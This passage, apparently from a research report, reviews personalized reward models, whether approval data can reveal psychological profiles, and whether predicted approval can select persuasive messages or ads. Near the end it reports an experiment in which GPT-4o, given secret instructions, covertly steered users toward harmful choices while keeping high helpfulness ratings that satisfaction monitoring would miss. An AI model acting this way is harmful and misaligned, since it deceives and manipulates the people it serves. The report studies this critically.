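| Test-time training | Changes to the model's weights | A few | — | 6 to 26 |

The results on real people for the first three designs come from Cai and colleagues. P-GenRM was tested on PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues built from the choices of 854 people on PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The benchmark includes only questions that seemed suitable for personalization and pairs of responses on which five AI judges disagreed. P-GenRM's larger gains may reflect a better method, a benchmark with more room for personalization, or both. With extra computation, P-GenRM's gains rose to 4.8 points on PRISM and 8.7 on Chatbot Arena.

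In Ryan and colleagues' own tests, a shared model beat all three of the earlier personalized methods they tried, including VPL and PAL. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas to the shared model made no difference beyond the margin of error. The comparison somewhat favored the shared model, because it trained on all the available choices, including those of people who had made too few to personalize for. But a company could also train a shared model on all its users' choices, so a personalized model still needs to outperform it.

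How much personalization appears to help also depends on which shared model it is compared with. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, separate from Ryan and colleagues' similarly named one, built from questions people had asked online. For each question, an AI wrote one response that met the asker's personal requirements and one that deliberately did not. On lifestyle questions, VPL scored 67.3%, almost ten points higher than a shared model that Ma and colleagues had trained themselves. But a publicly available shared reward model of the same size scored 67.0% without any information about the person.

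Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, at up to 75.9%, also without any information about the person. Ma and colleagues explain that personal requirements partly overlap with what most people want. Human raters also found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful in general, which makes it easier for a shared model to identify them. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the responses.

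Human inconsistency also limits how accurate any of these models can be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 68% of repeated choices matched, which gives a rough idea of the limit. If people were equally unsure about every pair, a perfect model would be right 80% of the time. If they were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would be right only 68% of the time. Although these limits come from different people and different responses, a model that predicts 65–75% of real choices may be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

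### Why simulated users are easier to predict

MRM gained about 20 points over a shared model on UF-P-2 but only 0.5 on PRISM. The two tests used different language models, but the users are probably the main reason for the gap. To create the UF-P benchmarks, researchers had GPT-4 score responses on qualities such as honesty, and a simulated user who cares about honesty always picks the response with the higher honesty score. PRISM's users are real people, whose preferences can vary with their mood, the topic and the day.

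PersonalLLM simulates users by combining existing reward models. Methods that model a person as a weighted mix of reward functions assume the same structure, so their success on PersonalLLM is weak evidence that real people's preferences have it.

Simulations can also make a shared model look worse than it would be in practice. If half of the users always choose A and the other half always choose B, a shared model can be right only half the time. That may be why Wang and colleagues' shared model scored 50% on UF-P-2. Kim and Kim's shared model scored 62% on a benchmark of the same name, so the gains reported in the two papers aren't comparable.

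Averages over real people hide failures too. Among the tenth of PRISM users whom MRM predicted worst, accuracy was about 38%, well below chance. Some of this is bad luck, since each person had only about three test conversations and ranking people by accuracy puts the unluckiest near the bottom. The model may also have learned some people's preferences backwards, but with so little data it is hard to tell.

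### When preferences change

People's preferences depend on the situation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants short answers while driving and more expressive ones at other times. A single user vector can average these into a preference for medium-length answers, which suits neither situation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, descriptions adapted to the current question predicted choices better than SynthesizeMe's fixed personas. On PRISM, the gain was 5.4 points with OpenAI's o3 model but only 1.7 with a much smaller model.

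Preferences also change over months and years, and these methods do little to account for that. P-GenRM picks a user's past choices at random, so it may base a rubric on old ones. Test-time training gives old and new comparisons the same influence. A user who has chosen long answers a hundred times and now wants short ones might have to choose short ones about a hundred times to cancel out the old preference.

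The benchmarks don't measure how quickly a profile goes out of date, because they don't test the same people again months later. Ryan and colleagues called for a dataset of feedback collected from the same people as they return to a chatbot over time. A company could keep its profiles current by training on live reactions, but this creates risks beyond inaccurate predictions.

### Memory, prompting and real products

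Developers can use a personalized reward model to improve responses in two ways. They can have the policy write several responses and show the user the one with the highest personal score, or they can use the scores to train the policy. Zhang and colleagues used the scores to train a policy with 8 billion parameters. AI judges rated how well its responses suited each user, and the average rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. A model almost nine times as large, without this training, scored 3.16. No human users rated the responses, so the gain is in approval as predicted by other AI models.

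Much of the personalization that people notice in chatbots doesn't require a personalized reward model, which scores responses for a particular person. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, keeps notes about the user from earlier conversations, and the policy can use them when it writes. Users can also ask for brief answers. The fact that a chatbot remembers someone's job and favorite tone is therefore no evidence that its developer has trained a personalized reward model.

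Notes about a user's past choices can still help predict that user's choices. Ryan and colleagues imitated ChatGPT's memory by having a language model write one to five insights after each past choice. On Chatbot Arena, giving these notes to an AI judge with 8 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 58.1%. With a larger model, the gain was less than one percentage point. These results have margins of error of about four points.

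*From Correctness to Preference* is closer to commercial use. Its researchers, some of whom work at Alibaba, trained an AI agent on two rewards, one for completing the task well and one for suiting the user. They tested it partly in an environment built from merchants' data on a major Chinese e-commerce platform. They also tried to separate what users like from what they choose because it is popular, so their reward model gives more weight to choices of unpopular items when estimating a user's own interests.

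In another test, the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time. The agent's overall score fell from 0.771 to 0.701 without its memory of useful skills, but only to 0.760 without the learned model of user preferences. Memory thus contributed more than six times as much as the preference model, although the agent still received some personal feedback from another AI model when the preference model was removed.

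This is good evidence that a large company is developing personalized rewards, but it doesn't establish that customers already use products trained with them. To establish that, a company would have to disclose that it trains models or selects responses using scores that depend on an individual's feedback. Outsiders can't easily infer this from a chatbot's behavior, because memory and prompting can produce similar answers.

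Companies may also be able to build better models than the published ones. Ryan and colleagues tested their method on people who had typically made fewer than 25 comparisons each, and they point out that a company could collect data from hundreds of conversations with the same user. In 2025, academic researchers had no large dataset of this kind from real users. When Cai and colleagues increased the number of training choices in the Reddit data from 100 to 150 per person, MRM's advantage over the shared model grew only from 1.0 to 1.2 points. But those people were all judging summaries, and people's tastes may differ much less in summaries than in months of private conversation.

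## Can a model of approval serve as a psychological profile?

A model of approval may be able to serve as a psychological profile, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have predicted personality, politics and other private attributes from Facebook Likes and from what people write to chatbots. No published study appears to have tested whether a personalized reward model's user vectors, or the choices behind them, reveal someone's traits, politics, health or vulnerabilities. The closest test, from November 2026, found that the user vectors contained almost nothing specific to each user.

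### Likes and reading habits

A Facebook Like is a simple form of approval, and a person's Likes can together reveal a lot about them. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used Likes to predict volunteers' traits, then compared the predictions with the volunteers' own profiles and test results. Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, their model could tell which was which 88% of the time. The equivalent figures were 95% for Black and white Americans and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. The first figure doesn't mean that 88% of the men the model would label gay are gay.

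Predictions of personality are less accurate. MindBlog (2015) quotes a follow-up by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, in which predictions from Likes correlated at 0.56 with people's own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for questionnaires their Facebook friends filled in about them. Other studies of social media have mostly found weaker correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites one meta-analysis with correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and another with an average of about 0.3.

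Many Likes also reveal more than chatbot feedback does. Someone who likes a politician's page has more or less announced a political view, whereas two chatbot answers to the same question may differ only in tone. The stories people enjoy are more comparable to chatbot feedback. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* trained a model on stories that Reddit users had read and commented on favorably, using one story per person. The model's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the questionnaire scores of 939 people, and only neuroticism (0.11) and openness (0.10) were clearly above zero. The paper's headline figure of 0.13 compares the predictions with personality scores that another model had inferred from users' comments. A longer reading record might work better, but predictions from people's own comments had a correlation of 0.33 with the questionnaire scores.

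### What people write to chatbots

A company that records users' approval usually has their conversations too. Language models can infer personality from text without being trained for the task. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) found an average correlation of 0.29 between users' questionnaire scores and the scores GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from their Facebook posts.

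How much a chat reveals about personality depends on what the chatbot asks. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot and then answer a 60-item questionnaire. The average correlation between the inferred personality scores and the questionnaire scores was 0.44 when the chatbot had secret instructions to assess personality, 0.22 when it was told only to get to know the person, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. People found the secret assessment as natural and pleasant as the getting-to-know-you chat, so a company could probe for personality without annoying its users.

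In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained small language models to sort people into three levels of each personality trait. Accuracy reached 61%, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each level was, because if most people were in the middle, always guessing "middle" would also score well. Cögendez and colleagues do report that accuracy for extraversion was 44% better than their baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on the topic, and a request to fix a spreadsheet probably reveals little about personality.

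Demographics are easier to infer. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages in which people described themselves, the researchers had a language model guess each person's demographics from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false ones, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model got country or gender right, it typically needed only the first 5% of a history.

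The mistakes followed a pattern. The model took technical questions as a sign of a male user, and it identified only half of the women correctly. It did not recognize any of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being that old. A profile built this way may therefore be reliable for people who fit a stereotype but systematically wrong about those who don't.

Often a user's health doesn't have to be inferred, because the user has stated it. Before any filtering, about a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, and nearly 23,000 of those concerned physical or mental health.

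### What the choices themselves reveal

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) warns that a person's choice between responses may reveal sensitive judgments or attributes, even when the prompts and responses themselves are harmless. This must be true of some comparisons, since anyone who consistently prefers the answer that defends abortion rights reveals something about their politics.

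It is also easy to read too much into a choice. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) has a language model describe the kind of user who would prefer one response to another, for example by their interests or personality. The description is a plausible explanation of the choice, but many different people could have made the same choice for other reasons. Even the personas that Ryan and colleagues generated from several of a user's choices were not very specific to that user.

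Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, examined the user vectors themselves. They split each user's weights into two parts:

user's weights = weights shared by everyone + this user's deviation

They fitted these to the choices of 1,029 people in PRISM and 200 people in a dataset called Community Alignment, who had typically made 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy should have fallen if the deviations described real individual tastes. In both datasets, a vector fitted to a randomly chosen stranger predicted a person's choices about as well as that person's own vector. Personalization did not improve predictions even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

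The method can find individual tastes when they are strong. With invented users who had conflicting preferences, a user's own vector beat a stranger's by 40 percentage points. When the researchers planted artificial preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that real preferences may be weaker, or may take a form their method misses. Other methods have beaten a shared model on PRISM by 0.5 to 2 points, so the choices probably contain some individual information. But a vector that fits a user no better than a stranger's vector does is useless as a profile of that user.

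The study also found a bug that had made an earlier method, LoRe, look much better than it was. LoRe's published code presented the chosen responses as ordinary text but put the rejected ones in brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart without learning anyone's preferences. Fixing this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

Researchers could test directly, without much difficulty, whether vectors reveal traits. PRISM includes participants' age, gender, religion and ethnicity, so they could fit user vectors to half of the participants, learn how the vectors relate to religion, and try to predict the religion of the other half. A negative result would not be conclusive because PRISM has at most 50 choices per person, as *Drift* (2025) points out. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) tried the reverse, using attributes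 such as age and gender to predict PRISM choices, and got neutral or negative results. Its researchers blame their synthetic training data. But if the attributes really don't help to predict the choices, the choices can't reveal much about the attributes.

The best reason to expect leakage comes from recommender systems, which also learn a vector for each user from what that user likes. *RAID* (2025) cites research in which simple models inferred private attributes from these vectors. An attacker who has the vectors and knows the true attributes of some users can train a model on those users and apply it to everyone else. The attacker may need to know the attributes of very few users. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) describes a study that inferred gender from ratings after only a small set of users had disclosed theirs. However, films and songs differ far more than two chatbot answers to the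 same question, so choices between answers may reveal less about a user.

Outsiders may not need access to the vectors to learn about a user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) partly reconstructed what an agent knew about its user from the choices it made. *InferPriv* (2026) tested assistants that knew sensitive facts about their users and wrote messages for them. Recipients who guessed once per reply uncovered these facts 16.8 percentage points more often than the assistants stated them outright. In one test, instructing the assistants to protect privacy eliminated outright disclosure, but 21–25% of the guessing attempts still succeeded. These assistants had learned the facts explicitly, so the results show how a profile can leak but do not test whether approval can create one.

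### Is it only taste in style?

Approval data may mostly record preferences about style, such as whether people like bullet points. There is some evidence for this. Eldagla and colleagues found that what the shared part of people's preferences added to an existing reward model was linked to confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, but not clearly to values or safety. The links were weak, however, and the one to diversity disappeared when a different AI model wrote the example texts used to define diversity. They also describe what people have in common, and people may not differ in the same ways. Further support comes from the Reddit reading model, which relied mainly on pronouns and function words, whereas the model of people's own comments relied more on content.

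Style can still be a clue to personality. The reading model was best at predicting neuroticism, and people high in neuroticism tended to read text with more self-focused language. A persuader who only wants to choose a tone might need only a record of someone's taste in tone, although Simchon and colleagues found that rewording ads to suit people's openness had a very small effect on how they rated the ads.

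The objection is much weaker when the answers differ in substance. Suppose a user repeatedly prefers replies that promise "I'll always be here for you" to replies that suggest calling a friend. This preference may be a sign of loneliness, and a manipulator could exploit that information. The skeptic seems mostly right about the public datasets, but they contain few conversations like this, and a companion app's records might contain many.

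### Prediction without a named trait

A targeter doesn't necessarily need to know that someone is lonely or neurotic. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how Kosinski and colleagues first compressed about 55,000 Likes into 100 numbers per person, which had no psychological names, and then used those numbers to predict traits and everything else. A targeter could use a user vector in the same way to predict people's responses.

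Suppose that a charity has user vectors for its supporters. It sends half of them an emotional appeal and the other half a factual one, chosen at random, and records who donates. It then fits a formula such as this one, with invented numbers:

advantage of the emotional appeal, in percentage points = −1 + 2 × first number + 0.5 × second number

For a supporter with the vector (1.2, −0.4), the emotional appeal has a predicted advantage of 1.2 points, so the charity sends it. For a supporter with the vector (0.2, −1.0), the predicted advantage is −1.1 points, so the charity sends the factual appeal. Nobody has to know what either number in the vector means. The formula can also use differences between people that no personality test measures.

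To use this shortcut, the charity needs records of what people did after seeing each appeal, and many of them if donations are rare. The vectors must also differ in ways that matter for donations. If they are as interchangeable as the ones Eldagla and colleagues examined, the charity can't use them to match appeals to people and should send everyone the same one.

### How prediction errors weaken matching

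Experimenters often match messages to traits that they have measured with a questionnaire. A targeter who has to predict the trait will get some people wrong, and this reduces the benefit. If predicted and true traits have a correlation of 0.4, people whom the model places one standard deviation above the average are really only 0.4 above it, on average. In a simple linear model, the effect of matching shrinks in proportion:

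effect with predicted traits = effect with true traits × correlation between predicted and true traits

Suppose matching messages to people's true traits has an effect of 0.20, expressed as a correlation. With predicted traits, the effect would fall to 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the groups are the same size and half of all participants are persuaded, the difference in persuasion rates between the groups would be 8 percentage points instead of 20.

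The table applies this to the correlations reported above. The last column gives the share of people the prediction would place on the correct side of the average, assuming that predicted and true traits follow bell curves. Guessing would place 50% correctly.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with questionnaire | What remains of an effect of 0.20 | Correct side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
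| Facebook Likes | 0.56 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Chat with secret personality assessment | 0.44 | 0.09 | 65% |
| Reddit comments | 0.33 | 0.07 | 61% |
| Facebook posts | 0.29 | 0.06 | 59% |
| Chat to get to know the user | 0.22 | 0.04 | 57% |
| Chat with an ordinary assistant | 0.12 | 0.02 | 54% |
| Stories read on Reddit | 0.05 | 0.01 | 52% |

Errors do more harm when a mismatched message puts people off. In the 2025 crime-prevention experiment, the mismatched ad did about twice as much harm among strong conservatives as the matched ad did good, both relative to the neutral ad. To beat the neutral ad, a campaign choosing between the two partisan ads would have had to identify strong conservatives correctly more than 68% of the time. For strong liberals, the threshold was 85%. A targeter can reduce such errors by tailoring messages only for people with extreme predicted scores, but then most people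 get the generic message.

The linear model may sometimes underestimate how useful a prediction is. It treats a prediction as useful only insofar as it agrees with the questionnaire, but Youyou and colleagues found that predictions from Likes forecast some outcomes, such as substance use, better than people's own answers did. This may be because behavior reveals things that people don't know about themselves or won't admit.

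The same problem arises when chatbots adapt to a user. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), inferring a user's personality trait from the conversation improved the systems' adaptation only about 40% as much as being told the trait. AI judges rated the adaptation, and the study did not measure persuasion. Even when told the trait, the systems barely adapted to introverted users, so a model with a correct profile may still use it poorly.

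### What approval adds to existing data

Advertisers can already infer a lot about people without approval data. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* cites a study that used the browsing histories of 250,000 people to infer age, gender, race, education and income. Zaman and Garimella compared data sources for 212 Indian users who had donated their search histories, YouTube histories and chats.

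| Attribute | F1 from ChatGPT history | Best F1 from search or YouTube history |
|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Chats were better for some attributes and searches for others, with mostly modest differences. (The gender scores look better than they are. With 174 men among the 212 users, always guessing "man" would score 0.74.)

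These results come from the text of people's messages, which a chatbot company has whether or not anyone presses a thumbs-up button. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) found that a language model could infer personal attributes with 55% accuracy from a user's query alone. Approval data would be worth collecting as a profile only if it improved on this. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) tested whether Facebook data improved on demographic data. They found that Likes and status updates explained an additional 6–16% of the variation in income. Nobody appears to have run the same kind of test on choices between chatbot responses.

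Approval data probably adds little about a person's age, income or religion. It may add more about how the person reacts to different ways of saying the same thing, which advertisers' records rarely capture. For example, a browsing history can show that someone is planning a trip to Rome, while a hundred choices between answers might show whether they prefer one confident recommendation or a list of options. A copywriter may find that preference more useful than a score for conscientiousness.

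## Can predicted approval be used to choose messages that change behavior?

A company could use predicted approval to choose persuasive messages, but it would probably gain little, because whether people like a message is a poor predictor of whether they act on it. It would gain more by retraining the same kind of model on clicks or purchases, as advertising researchers have done since 2019. The company could also give a chatbot a hidden goal while keeping its agreeable manner. In an experiment with 233 people, chatbots with hidden goals moved many participants toward harmful choices, and most participants still called them helpful.

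Ranking messages by predicted approval changes behavior only if people tend to act on what they like. Retraining the model on clicks or purchases removes the need for that assumption but requires records of what people did. Giving a chatbot a hidden goal requires neither the assumption nor the records, only that people trust the chatbot and that a company is willing to abuse that trust.

### Liking a message and acting on it

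Predicted approval can be a poor guide to whether a message will change behavior. People may enjoy a funny car ad and send it to their friends without ever thinking of buying the car. Few people enjoy a final notice from the electric company, but many pay when they get one. A personalized reward model may not even predict approval of these messages well, because it learns from choices between answers to the user's own questions. Someone who likes short, confident answers about cooking may not like short, confident fundraising letters.

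Some evidence suggests that approval and persuasion are correlated. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, the meta-analysis that Simchon and colleagues cite, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought messages were and their attitudes. It concluded that such judgments are useful for testing messages in advance. But this correlation compares people, whereas choosing a message requires comparing messages. In this invented example, two smokers rate two antismoking ads, and each ad changes their motivation to quit.

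| Smoker | Ad | Rating | Gain in motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who already wants to quit | A | 9 | 7 |
| Anna | B | 8 | 8 |
| Ben, who doesn't | A | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | B | 2 | 2 |

Across the four rows, ratings and gains have a correlation of 0.95. But both smokers rate ad A higher, even though ad B works better on both of them. A campaign that relied on the ratings would choose the less effective ad for each smoker. The correlation is high only because Anna is more receptive than Ben to any ad about quitting.

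Ratings of persuasiveness have been a poor guide to which message works better. In 151 comparisons, the message that people rated as more persuasive was the more effective one 58% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance. These ratings were averaged across groups. One person's approval might better predict what works on that person, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Measuring how a message changes people works better than asking their opinion of it. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. Intentions were an especially good guide to behavior. A campaign can therefore show different messages to random groups and ask what they intend to do. This may not hold for conversations with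 AI, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behavior most. A thumbs up on a message doesn't measure attitudes toward the product or intentions to buy it.

### Choosing the best of 16 messages

Predicted approval can help choose among many messages even if it only weakly predicts their effect on behavior. For example, a language model could write 16 versions of an appeal, and a reward model could pick the one with the highest predicted approval. If predicted approval has a correlation of 0.3 with a message's effect on behavior, and both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two random messages would be more effective about 60% of the time.

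The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen message therefore stands out by 1.77 standard deviations in predicted approval, but its effect stands out by only 0.3 times as much:

expected gain = 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations

If the effects of different messages have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the chosen message would persuade about half a percentage point more people than one picked at random. The chosen message would still be worse than average about 29% of the time.

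One percentage point is plausible for political ads. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 ads that Democratic and other left-leaning American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The data included every experiment in the testing company's archive, so campaigns could not withhold unfavorable results. The table gives the ads' effects on vote choice in percentage points. The last two columns apply the calculation above, first with a correlation of 0.3 and then with a perfect proxy.

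| Ads | Average effect | Standard deviation of effects | Gain from best of 16, correlation 0.3 | Gain from best of 16, perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 races | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 2.65 |
| 2020 races below president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 2020 presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

These effects come from surveys taken right after people saw an ad, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in a real campaign. But the gains at a correlation of 0.3 are still 20–35% of the average ad's effect. A campaign pays for airtime whichever ad it runs, so a gain of that size would be well worth having.

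The correlation of 0.3 is the most doubtful part of the calculation. A reward model only predicts approval, and does so imperfectly. If its scores correlated at 0.5 with a person's actual approval, approval correlated at 0.3 with the effect, and the scores held no other information about it, the scores would correlate at 0.15 with the effect and the gain would be 0.26 standard deviations. If approval predicts the effect as poorly as some of the comparisons between messages suggest, the gain would be close to zero.

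A shared reward model can also rank 16 messages, so it might provide most of the gain without personalization. If the shared model's scores correlated at 0.25 with the effect and the personalized model's at 0.30, personalization would add only 0.05 × 1.77 = 0.09 standard deviations.

Writing more messages compensates poorly for a weak proxy. The highest-scoring of 1,000 messages is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean score, so with a correlation of 0.3 the gain would be 0.97 standard deviations. A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 would achieve slightly more with only 16 messages. The highest-scoring message out of 1,000 is also more likely than the highest-scoring out of 16 to be one that the reward model has badly misjudged.

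One alternative to using a reward model is professional judgment, which is poor. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which researchers measured the effects of 172 political messages in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 political practitioners to predict them. The practitioners did barely better than chance and no better than members of the public. Experience and expertise in the issue didn't help. A reward model with a correlation of 0.3 would be an improvement.

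General rules about what makes a good ad don't help much. Hewitt and colleagues found that the features associated with stronger ads in 2018 did not predict which ads worked in similar races in 2020. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reports that the typical design choice makes only a small difference, a correlation of about 0.10, and that the option that is better on average can be worse in a particular case. A reward model trained on old data could also fail to predict which messages will work in a new campaign.

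A campaign with enough money can do better by testing the messages themselves. In simulations, Hewitt and colleagues found that campaigns might do best to spend more than 10% of their media budget on such experiments. Predicted approval would then be most useful for choosing which few of many drafts to test. It might also appeal to a small company that has a chatbot and user ratings but can't afford experiments.

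### Retraining on clicks and purchases

A company that records what people do can use nearly the same method to train a reward model on that behavior instead of on approval. Meta did this with AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of advertisers' text on Facebook. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, started with past ads for which an advertiser had tried several texts while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. In each pair of texts, they treated the one with the higher click rate as the preferred response. They fitted a reward model to these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry formula, then trained AdLlama to write text that scored highly. They also had to penalize length, because AdLlama tended to write ads that were too long.

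In early 2024, Meta randomly assigned about half of 34,849 American advertisers to get AdLlama for ten weeks. The others got a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate. An increase of that size would raise a 2% click rate to about 2.13%.

Better wording may not explain the whole 6.7% gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so Facebook's delivery system, which favors the versions that perform best, had more to choose from. This doesn't matter to an advertiser who only wants clicks, but it does matter to anyone using the 6.7% to measure how much more persuasive the text was.

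Clicks are also a proxy. Jiang and colleagues note that advertisers usually want purchases, but purchases are so rare that data on them would be much noisier than click data. In the Facebook beauty campaign, matched ads brought more purchases but no more clicks, so a reward model trained on the campaign's clicks would not have detected the difference.

AdLlama's reward model is also not personalized. It gives each text one score, based on the behavior of the thousands of people who saw it. Individual scores would be much harder to learn, because one person sees a given ad a few times at most and usually scrolls past. Approval data could help, because chatbot users may judge hundreds of answers in the time it takes them to buy one advertised product. A company could learn user vectors from those judgments and use its few purchase records only to learn which vectors go with which purchases.

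The best case for reusing a model of approval is when its vectors describe each person and purchases are the goal. This works only if the vectors capture differences between individuals. In the public datasets that Eldagla and colleagues examined, a stranger's vector worked about as well as the person's own.

In online shopping, approval and behavior are already hard to separate. The personalized reward in *From Correctness to Preference* combines a description of the user with records of which items users have interacted with, so its model of "preference" is partly a model of what people do.

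### An agreeable chatbot with a hidden goal

A company could also give a chatbot a secret goal, such as selling a particular product, while still training it to be pleasant. The company could then use approval to keep people talking to the chatbot and trusting it, even if approval didn't predict their behavior. Often several answers would please a user about equally, and if the chatbot always gave the one that suited a sponsor, its ratings might hardly change.

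Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether people could resist such a chatbot. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations involving either shopping, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful product, for instance, had a low price but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the four options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

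The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the chatbot. One was neutral and meant to help. Another had secret instructions to steer the user toward a particular harmful option, and its prompt listed a reward of 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful option, and none for the good one. The third had the same hidden goal and also a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

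| Result | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Shopping: found the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Shopping: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
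| Emotional: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional: found the chatbot helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row. The figures in the table match the effect size that the paper reports. Switching from one harmful option to another also counts as a switch to a harmful option.)

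Giving GPT-4o the list of tactics as well as the hidden goal didn't lead to more harmful switches than the hidden goal alone, and more of the shoppers became suspicious. GPT-4o could presumably make a bad option sound attractive without the list.

In the emotional situations, people rated the chatbot with a hidden goal helpful about as often as the neutral one. A company that monitored only user satisfaction could therefore miss this kind of manipulation, and so could a reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings.

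The experiment is less informative about personalization because all three chatbots, including the neutral one, received the participant's scores on a short personality test. Comparing them therefore can't show whether the scores made manipulation easier. Shoppers with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches. If this holds up, a profile might be more useful for finding vulnerable people than for choosing words. But the researchers tested many characteristics, so one or two would probably look important by chance.

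The size of the effect in real life is also unclear. Participants chose between unbranded, imaginary products with no money at stake, and they had little reason to doubt the chatbot or look up its claims. No group decided without a chatbot, so the gap of 33 percentage points between the shopping groups combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants, uses a better comparison because its control groups read information cards instead of talking to an AI.

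On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, some of whom might be easier to manipulate. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones have outperformed professional canvassers at persuading people. The percentages shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but the experiment is good evidence that people often can't tell a helpful chatbot from one that is working against them.

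### Who has both the data and a motive?

The organizations that have the approval data, a motive to reuse it in these ways, and control over what users read are AI companies that earn money from advertising or shopping. Political campaigns have the motive but lack people's chatbot histories. University researchers have nothing to sell, and their public datasets are small.

OpenAI, the clearest example, began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the ads' annualized revenue at $1 billion by the end of August, from tens of thousands of advertisers. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The labeled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid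 plan.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, the company's system chooses ads by considering the current conversation, each ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about which conversations would suit the ad. If the user has turned on personalization, it also considers "select signals from a user's broader ChatGPT experience". Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auctions for ad space.

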